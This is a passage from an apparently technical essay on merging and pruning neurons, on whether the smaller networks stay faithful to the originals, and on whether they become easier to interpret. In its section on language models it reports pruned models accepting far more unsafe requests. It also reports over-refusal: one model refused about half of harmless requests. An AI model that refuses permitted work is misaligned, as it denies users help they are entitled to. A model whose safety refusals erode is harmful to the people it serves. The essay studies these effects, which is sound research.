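Neurons that differ on one rare input can still count as duplicates, as an earlier example showed. To see what merging does to such a pair, suppose two neurons have identical activations on all common inputs: 1 on a third of them, 2 on a third and 0 on a third. On one input in 10,000, the first neuron has an activation of 3 and the second has 0. Over 10,000 inputs, the products of their activations add up to 3,333 × (1 + 4) = 16,665. The squares add up to 16,674 for the first neuron and 16,665 for the second, so their cosine is

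16,665 / √(16,674 × 16,665) ≈ 0.9997

A method with a threshold of 0.999 will merge them. Using correlation instead doesn't help, because it comes to 0.9993.

If both outgoing weights are 1, the next unit should receive 3 on the rare input. Keeping only the first neuron and giving it both weights doubles this to 6, while keeping only the second reduces it to 0. Fitting the new weight to recorded activations barely changes the result, since the first neuron's weight becomes 1.9995 instead of 2. Yet even if the merged network gets every rare input wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points.

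The exception could be much more common and still go undetected. The cosine drops below 0.999 only when the rare input accounts for more than about one in 2,700 inputs. With the correlation threshold of 0.99 that Plate and colleagues use, the limit is about one in 670. Their other test wouldn't prevent the merger either, because it allows one neuron to be active without the other on up to 5% of the probe inputs.

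A random probe set of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including the rare input. Without it, the two neurons look like exact duplicates. Ashok and colleagues prove that merging neurons with identical activations on a chosen set of inputs leaves the network's output on that set unchanged. The proof would apply here, but it would not cover the rare input, because that input is outside the set.

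### Which images pruned classifiers forget

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) ran an early large study of which inputs a network handles worse when it is made smaller. They trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning, and 30 without pruning, all from random starting weights. They pruned by gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training.

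They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had changed by a different amount from overall accuracy. They also checked, for each of the 50,000 test images, whether the most common label among the pruned networks matched the most common label among the unpruned ones.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average | Images with a new most common label |
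|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% removal, accuracy was about four points lower, but the most common label changed for one image in ten. Some classes did better than the average and others worse, and the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

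The figures for light pruning may be mostly noise. With 1,000 tests at the 5% significance level, about 50 classes would appear affected even if pruning had no effect. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy at 76.65% but still produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 relabelled images, more images than 30% pruning produced. The increases at 70% and 90% pruning are too large to be noise.

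Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones the pruned networks had relabelled. Of the relabelled images, 43.6% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. The relabelled images were also more likely to show several objects (59.2% against 39.5%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.1% against 8.9%), but no more likely to be blurred or otherwise corrupted.

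The unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of these images correctly, so some of the predictions that pruning changed were close to guesses. An engineer might not mind these changes, but someone who uses the smaller network to explain the original needs it to make the same mistakes.

Pruned networks were also less accurate than unpruned networks on distorted pictures. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 7.7% lower on pictures with altered brightness and 40.1% lower on those with shot noise, a kind of random speckle, both relative to the unpruned networks' accuracy on the same pictures. An evaluation on clean pictures would not have shown most of this loss.

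### Which groups of people the errors fall on

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to decide whether the celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows approximate error rates for men and women before and after pruning.

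| Error | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| Women wrongly called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.3% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall performance by doing worse on rare groups, and they emphasise the first two rows. The rate at which older men were wrongly called blond roughly doubled. But men's rate started so low that an increase of half a percentage point looks large in relative terms, and the increase in missed blondes was greater for women. When all errors are counted, the relative increase was almost the same for men (24.5%) and women (24.7%). The difference by age was clearer, with an increase of 35.8% for older people and 20.6% for younger people. Pruning redistributed the errors in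 this experiment, but whether men or women were affected more depends on which errors are counted.

Later work also found that heavy pruning needn't increase bias. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova (2023) used the same photographs and type of network, and removed 80% to 99.5% of the weights. Some networks with fewer than 10% of their weights left were as accurate as unpruned ones and not substantially more biased. When still more weights were removed, the networks became less certain and more biased.

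These studies removed individual weights during training, but it is reasonable to infer that merging similar neurons would also do most damage on rare inputs. This is because a similarity threshold applies to an average over the probe set, which common inputs dominate. But merging compensates for much of what deletion would lose. The pruned networks in Hooker and colleagues' studies also had no individual originals to compare them with, so the results show what networks trained with fewer weights tend to get wrong. Merging could change a particular network in other ways.

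Plate and colleagues give more direct evidence because they removed rarely active neurons and merged similar ones in finished networks without retraining them. Their networks predicted numbers instead of classifying pictures. In one test, five networks, each with five layers of 25 neurons, approximated a hilly surface. The reduction raised the average error more than fourfold, from 0.023 to 0.101. R², a common measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.9997 to 0.9875. Plate and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to individual networks for which their standard thresholds were too permissive. The same threshold can therefore be safe for one network and harmful to another of the same design, and an average over networks, like an average over inputs, can hide a bad merger.

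### Skills and refusals in language models

Recent studies of language models measure a wider range of behaviour, but they don't merge similar neurons either. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small models, each with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose layers whose output was similar to their input, a much coarser kind of redundancy than two similar neurons.

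The damage was very uneven. In every model, the score for calling software tools correctly fell to at most 5% of its original value, and the score for school mathematics fell to at most 7%. Instruction following kept between 20% and 66% of its original score. Factual knowledge seemed to hold up best, at 57% to 87%, but that test had four options per question, so guessing alone scores 25%. After correction for guessing, one model had no measurable knowledge left and another had kept 68%. An average of all the scores would have hidden both the collapse in mathematics and the differences between models.

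Removing part of each layer might have a different effect from removing whole layers. Dhoka and colleagues cite a study of models from the same Llama-3.2 family in which narrowing the layers could remove knowledge but leave instruction following intact. Narrowing is closer to removing neurons, and the result suggests that facts may be more vulnerable than general skills. A similarity threshold can miss rare inputs, such as a fact that comes up in one text out of 10,000.

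Pruning also made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of a set of these requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar loss in Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the model wrongly accepted 35.3% of requests after pruning with a standard method, and 21.6% after pruning with a version that protects the parts most important for refusing.

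But pruning doesn't have to weaken refusals. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) presents a pruning method meant to make a model safer. After half its weights were removed, the same Llama model scored 91.6% on a safety test, with only small losses on two tests of language understanding. The unpruned model scored 90.2% even with a prompt that told it to be safe. On Vicuna-7B, the method achieved only 6.3%. A large rise in refusals is as much a failure of fidelity as a large fall, and an average over ordinary tasks may not show either.

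Average safety scores can also mislead. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), which studies models stored at lower precision, warns that an average bias score doesn't show whether compression has made a model biased on questions where it previously wasn't. It recommends counting the questions where this happens and checking how often the model still answers "unknown" when it should.

### Retraining can restore accuracy and reduce fidelity

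Retraining on correct answers after a removal pushes the network towards those answers even where the original network was wrong. In an invented example, the original gets 90 of 100 inputs right. Merging neurons adds six mistakes and changes nothing else. Retraining then corrects those six, corrects six of the original's own mistakes, and introduces six new ones. Accuracy returns to 90%, but the network now answers 12 inputs differently from the original.

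| Network | Correct answers | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100 |
| After the merger | 84 | 94 |
| After retraining | 90 | 88 |

Retraining has fully restored the network's accuracy, but its outputs now agree with the original network's less than they did straight after the merger.

In Dhoka and colleagues' results, a pruned and retrained model had almost the same average safety score as the original but refused only about half as many unsafe requests. The score was the average of how often a model refused unsafe requests and how often it complied with harmless ones. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones, so it scored (97 + 49)/2 = 73%. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, so it scored (50 + 94)/2 = 72%, which is 99% of the original score.

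That retraining used no safety examples. When the retraining data included some, the model again refused more than half of the harmless requests, as the original had. A model's behaviour after retraining can depend on the mix of retraining data as well as on what was removed.

Retraining can also make a pruned model better than the original at some tasks. Llama-3.2-1B produced valid JSON, a structured data format, for 32% of prompts before pruning, about 2% after pruning and about 48% after retraining. Dhoka and colleagues had the original model write the training answers, which should help the pruned model behave like the original, but they kept only the answers that were valid or correct. The pruned model therefore learned only from the original's successes. The improvement is useful in a product, but a researcher could no longer use the smaller model to find out why the original failed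 so often.

Keeping the original's wrong answers in the training data would avoid this problem, but it would still only encourage the outputs to match. In the hilly-surface test, Plate and colleagues trained smaller networks from random starting weights to reproduce the originals' outputs. These students had an average error of 0.035, compared with 0.023 for the originals and 0.101 for the merged networks. But they divided the inputs into an average of 4,321 regions within which no neuron switches on or off, compared with 6,717 for the originals. Their neurons also did not come from the originals, so the students revealed the least about the original neurons even though their outputs were the most faithful in the experiment.

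Refitting only the outgoing weights of the layer where neurons were removed is a compromise between no retraining and retraining the whole network. The remaining neurons in that layer keep their incoming weights, so they still respond to the same inputs. Training the whole network further can give those neurons new functions, as happened in Lo and colleagues' experiment.

### Checking a smaller network against the original

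Before looking for similar neurons, a researcher should set aside a second probe set only for checking. If the same inputs are used to choose the pairs, fit the new weights and judge the result, the mergers will look better than they are. To have a 95% chance of including an input that occurs once in n, the second set needs about 3n inputs, or 30,000 for the rare input in the earlier example. Even if the original and merged networks agree on 3,000 random inputs, they could plausibly disagree on up to about 0.1% of inputs.

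Claims about accuracy need a calculation too. If d is the share of answers that flip and m is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy, Singh calculates that the test needs about

(2.49 / m)² × d

questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within m of each other. With 12% flips and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 1,855 questions. A margin of one point takes four times as many. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results.

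The next check is whether the original and pruned networks agree on each input. For a classifier, this means counting every changed label, including changes from one wrong label to another, and calculating the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs to detect changes in confidence. For a language model, both networks should predict the next token from the same preceding text, as in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), because if each continues its own text, one early difference can change everything that follows.

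Some disagreement may have nothing to do with the removal. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by changing the software, restarting it or processing the inputs in different batches. The scoring rule must also stay the same. Singh found that changing how a program extracted the final answer from one model's text raised the model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was identical.

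A good overall agreement rate still leaves rare and shifted inputs to check. The most useful ones are those on which a removed neuron and its replacement differ most. If neuron 2 had an outgoing weight of b and the merger replaced its activation h₂ with αh₁, a program can run through a large collection of inputs and sort them by

| b (h₂ − αh₁) |

In the earlier example, the rare input would come first in the list. One can also sort inputs by how much the final output changed. *Compress and Compare* (2024) presents an interactive tool that does this without labels for sex, age or other groups, and demonstrates it on photographs. The researcher should also test inputs unlike the probe set, such as distorted pictures, rare facts, and both unsafe and harmless requests, and report the results for each kind separately.

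Next, the researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer, compensates for them in the same way, and repeats this with several random choices. If the random removals preserve the outputs equally well, the layer had spare capacity, and the similarity of the chosen neurons does not explain the result. This is a serious possibility, since Nanda and colleagues found that a random fifth of a layer could support nearly the same accuracy as the whole. Without refitting the weights after the random removals, removing similar neurons would look better merely because it was better compensated. Controls with resampled activations, described in the previous section, help to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unusual activation.

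Finally, the researcher compares activations inside the two networks. After a merger without retraining, every remaining neuron still has a counterpart in the original, so one can calculate how far each neuron's activations have moved. For a whole layer, a simple measure is

‖H − H′‖² / ‖H‖²

where H holds the original activations of the remaining neurons on the check inputs, and H′ holds their activations in the smaller network. Going through the layers in order shows where the error starts and whether later layers reduce it or enlarge it. Small values everywhere are good evidence that the remaining neurons still respond as they did. It is also worth ablating the same neuron in both networks and comparing the effects on the output, since a merged neuron can keep its old activations while carrying the outgoing weights of several others.

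## Whether a network with fewer neurons is easier to understand

A smaller network could be easier to understand in at least four ways:

- It has fewer parts to explain.
- Its neurons are easier to label.
- Each behaviour depends on a smaller circuit.
- People who study it get better at predicting what it will do.

A network with fewer neurons can be harder to understand. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons that each respond to one concept, and a smaller layer does the same job with 100 neurons that each respond to three concepts. The smaller layer has half as many neurons but needs 300 labels instead of 200.

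Predicting a network's behavior better is probably closest to what people mean by understanding it, but pruning studies rarely measure this. Predictions based on the pruned network can help someone understand the original only if they also hold for the original.

### Fewer parts

In *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, Knauth (2020) reduced a network to two neurons. The original network had three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and predicted which home loans would default, using 55 facts about each loan. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula across any range of inputs where no neuron switches on or off. Knauth collected the formulas that the network used on the data and built a new network with one hidden layer of 201 neurons, each computing one of these formulas. Knauth then repeatedly deleted the neuron with the smallest outgoing weight and refitted the outgoing weights of the rest.

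| Network | Accuracy on test loans |
|---|---|
| Original, three layers of 10 neurons | 75.3% |
| One layer of 201 neurons | 76.6% |
| 17 neurons | 76.8% |
| 3 neurons | 76.0% |
| 2 neurons | 75.9% |

The two-neuron network is small enough to write out in full. It divides the loans into two groups and applies one formula to each, so a plot of the formulas' weights has two lines instead of about 200. But each formula still has 55 weights, and some of them look wrong. In the smaller group, a better credit score raises the predicted risk of default. Knauth explains that this group contains only safe loans, and that the formula's constant is low enough that the network predicts none of them will default. So the strange weights never change a prediction in the data, but a reader can't tell this from the formula alone.

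The reduction is also smaller than it looks, because the original network had only 30 neurons and the 201 came from Knauth's reconstruction. Knauth reports accuracy but not how often the networks agreed on individual loans. With error rates of 24.7% and 24.1%, the original and the two-neuron network could in principle disagree on almost half of them. Since Knauth chose neurons by their outgoing weights, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing similar ones.

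### Clearer labels

Abbasi-Asl and Yu connected pruning with interpretation in 2017. Their method, CAR (for "classification accuracy reduction"), repeatedly removes the filter whose removal lowers an image classifier's accuracy least. Many of the removed filters looked redundant, because other filters responded to similar patterns. This suggests that a network can often do without filters that look like duplicates, but it doesn't suggest that the remaining filters are easier to label.

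Labelling neurons by eye is subjective, so later studies used network dissection. This method, described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), measures how well each unit's activity matches a visual concept, such as a colour, texture or object. A unit that matches a concept closely enough is labelled with that concept.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) used the method on image networks from which they had removed individual weights. After they removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the original network still were. But as they removed more weights, fewer of the units that stayed interpretable still recognised the same concept. If, for example, three quarters of them did, about 60 of every 100 original labels would still be right.

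*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Frankle and Bau found the units of pruned classifiers no easier to interpret, as did von Rad and Seuffert in 2024. Zhang's own experiments suggest why such comparisons can mislead. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a transformer image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same retraining as a control.

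For each class of image, Zhang then took the 50 hidden neurons in the last block that most influenced the class's score, and measured how well each one separated that class from the others. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 |
| Retrained without pruning | 0.773 |
| 70% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.791 |
| 90% of weights removed, then retrained | 0.774 |

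Retraining made the neurons less specific, and pruning 70% of the weights slightly reversed this. Without the control, pruning would have seemed to be the cause. In a related model, DeiT-B, pruning made the neurons less specific even after allowing for retraining, so pruning has no consistent benefit or harm.

### Smaller circuits

Zhang also looked for each class's circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decision about that class when every other node is set to its average activation. The 74,160 nodes include hidden neurons and parts of the attention layers. Circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original network, and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned networks. Retraining alone accounted for some of this increase, and none of Zhang's alternative measurements gave clearly smaller circuits.

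The circuits did have fewer weights, about a third as many after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%. But the whole network had lost weights too, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights didn't fall. The remaining weights also formed more clearly separated groups. A diagram of the pruned network's connections would therefore look simpler, even though each decision involves as many nodes as before.

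These comparisons depend on how a researcher finds the circuits. A circuit can be smaller because it reproduces the network's decisions less well, so Zhang trimmed all the circuits for a class until they matched their own networks equally closely. Layer normalisation can also amplify the few nodes that remain after an ablation, which can make a small circuit look sufficient when it isn't. When Zhang didn't limit this amplification, pruned networks appeared to have smaller circuits.

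There is good evidence that the weights in Zhang's circuits matter for recognizing their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the network's weights without retraining, then put back those that had belonged to a class's circuit in the original network. Across 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage to the predicted probabilities (measured on a logarithmic scale). Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For example, removing the weights reduced accuracy on pictures of American alligators from 92% to 48%, and putting back the circuit's weights restored it to 92%.

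However, Zhang deleted weights and kept every neuron. Merging five copies of one detector would remove four nodes from a circuit, which deleting weights cannot do. Zhang's results are therefore strong evidence against expecting sparser weights to make a network's decisions simpler, but weaker evidence about merging duplicates.

### Neurons that respond to several things

One of the two Rashomon ridge proposals treated prunability as a sign of interpretability. A commenter doubted this and suggested looking instead for sparsity, or for neurons that match categories people use. A member of the team agreed that such neurons would help but said they aren't enough if many others remain unintelligible. If safety requires understanding the whole network, even 1% that nobody understands could be dangerous. On this view, having few things to understand is necessary but not sufficient.

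A network with few neurons can still contain many concepts to understand, because many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated concepts). Merging exact duplicates doesn't separate those concepts.

Merging near-duplicate neurons can make a network harder to understand. Suppose neuron 1 responds to horses and cats, and neuron 2 to horses and dogs, always with an activation of 1. The next layer can tell the animals apart because a cat activates only the first neuron, a dog only the second, and a horse both. Two neurons represent three concepts, an arrangement called superposition. It works as long as cats and dogs rarely appear together, because together they would activate both neurons, just as a horse does.

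Now suppose that 99 pictures show a horse, one shows a cat and one shows a dog. The activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so both neurons look like horse detectors and a search for duplicates would select them. If neuron 1 takes over neuron 2's outgoing weights, the next layer can't tell a cat from a horse and no longer detects dogs.

Retraining might restore the lost distinctions, but a narrower layer has less room for them. A layer of 200 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of 300 concepts, so some neurons must respond to more than one concept or the layer must drop some. In Lo and colleagues' retrained language model, described earlier, one neuron began responding to place names while still responding to part of the mixture of concepts it had responded to before.

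### Fewer connections instead of fewer neurons

If superposition is common, the network that is easiest to understand may have more neurons than the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI start from the hypothesis that ordinary networks approximate much larger ones whose connections are few and untangled. They trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Limiting connections also discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs for one concept.

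Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with all other nodes fixed at their average values. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

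The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another tells the two kinds apart. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model, and that a very long list would dilute the average. Both predictions held in the complete model, not just in the circuit. These correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than a small number of nodes. But the researchers chose circuits that looked simple for close study, and each took about a day of a researcher's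 time.

Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both their predictions and their circuits. By this measure, models with more neurons and fewer connections per neuron were easier to understand, whereas the case for removing neurons would suggest the opposite.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that are also used for other things. In a comment on leogao's 2025 announcement of the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably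 involve far more than a few neurons.

A sparse model is also a different model from the one people use. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about the method, treats clean circuits as a good enough reason to train a new model. Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

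### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they didn't show how the models really worked:

- The search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori asked for "is" after sentences about a male name and "when" after those about a female name. About 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she".
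- One circuit left out an important step. In the complete model, an attention head looked back at the name in the sentence. In the circuit, the same head attended to every word equally, and the task still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One had positive activations on male names in the complete model and negative activations on female names in the circuit.
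- Some circuits gave different answers on slightly different inputs.

The last problem arose with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits predicted the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. This rule works on those sentences but fails whenever the names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences.

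Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, and leaves open whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori may have made the problem worse by setting the excluded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". In the replies, someone who had found that setting nodes to zero gave larger circuits was surprised by this result, but praised the evidence that nodes behave differently in the circuit.

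Another reply explains that a search over a large network could produce a misleading circuit by choosing nodes to ablate whose effects cancel in a way that gives the right answer. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate, so that the circuit has to work whichever of them are missing. Removing neurons only because they are similar makes such accidents less likely, but trying many similarity thresholds and keeping the most accurate result brings back some of the risk.

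A third reply, more sceptical of Drori's argument, is that anyone who searches through enough scrap metal will eventually find a piece that works as a screw, but that doesn't mean we can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose from its shape. This is a fair response to the evidence from the nonsensical task, since a search that can find false circuits may also find true ones. It doesn't address the evidence from the pronouns, where the circuit and the model gave different answers.

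Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the complete model ruins the model's performance on the task. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but not that it uses them the way the isolated circuit does. An explanation that is correct on one task may still be incomplete. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different inputs, and tries to explain individual weights over all the training data instead.

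### Describing the original network differently

Researchers may not have to change a network to find small circuits in it. Arora and colleagues traced circuits of about 100 neurons in unmodified language models. They found that describing a model's computations takes no more hidden neurons than sparse autoencoder features, although many researchers had turned to autoencoders because they expected neurons to be too tangled. This weakens the case for deleting duplicates to explain a single behaviour, since most of the model's neurons don't need an explanation. But the doubts about uniqueness and cancellation described above still apply to small circuits, and one person who replied to Drori suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar problem.

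Researchers can also describe a layer in terms of combinations of neurons, as PCA does. This removes redundancy from the description without changing the network. The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and other researchers proposed in 2024, drops combinations that don't affect the next layer and chooses the rest so that each interacts with as few of the next layer's combinations as possible. It found sparser interactions than PCA in small networks for arithmetic and image classification, but brought no substantial improvement in language models.

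Some newer results are more encouraging. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of trained language models in terms of sparser factors and found smaller circuits that matched the models' outputs equally well. They suggest that this works better than pruning because it creates new units, whereas pruning keeps units that dense training had already organised.

New units can also be harder to interpret than the ones they replace. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* found that the units of image networks matched human concepts better than random mixtures of those units did, although the mixtures were equally powerful. Averaging dissimilar neurons could likewise turn units with clear labels into a mixture without one.

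Even when the features are good, the connections between them can be misleading. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, warns of "interference weights". Features in a transformer interact through a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so two features that are never active together can appear to have a strong connection that has no useful function.

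A description of a network can also predict its outputs correctly but get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular circuit-tracing method on a toy model whose workings were known. The method could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results.

### What each approach keeps of the original

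A third option is to group similar neurons without deleting or redefining them. If five neurons detect the same curved edge, a researcher can give them one label, record their total contribution to the next layer, and ablate them together. This saves nearly as much labelling as merging them, and the researcher can split the group again if the grouping proves wrong.

| Approach | What it keeps | What it can lose or hide |
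|---|---|---|
| Removing or merging similar neurons | The outputs, as far as tests can show | Cases in which the neurons differed |
| Re-describing the layer | The whole network | Whatever the description leaves out or gets wrong |
| Grouping similar neurons | The whole network, including each neuron | Differences between neurons that share a label |

In the earlier example, two neurons differ on one rare input. Merging them makes the network wrong on that input, and the mistake can't be detected from the smaller network alone. If the researcher groups the neurons instead, the network's output doesn't change. The group's label may be wrong for the rare input, but anyone who checks can see that one neuron is on and the other is off.

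Gao and colleagues did something close to grouping when they simplified the bracket circuit by hand. They removed a few nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, in effect treating several nodes as one. They thought the redundancy was probably harmless but warned that lumping nodes together can hide superposition. Grouping the two neurons from the animal example under the label "horse" would hide it, because the label leaves out the cats and dogs, which can be detected only from the differences between the two neurons.
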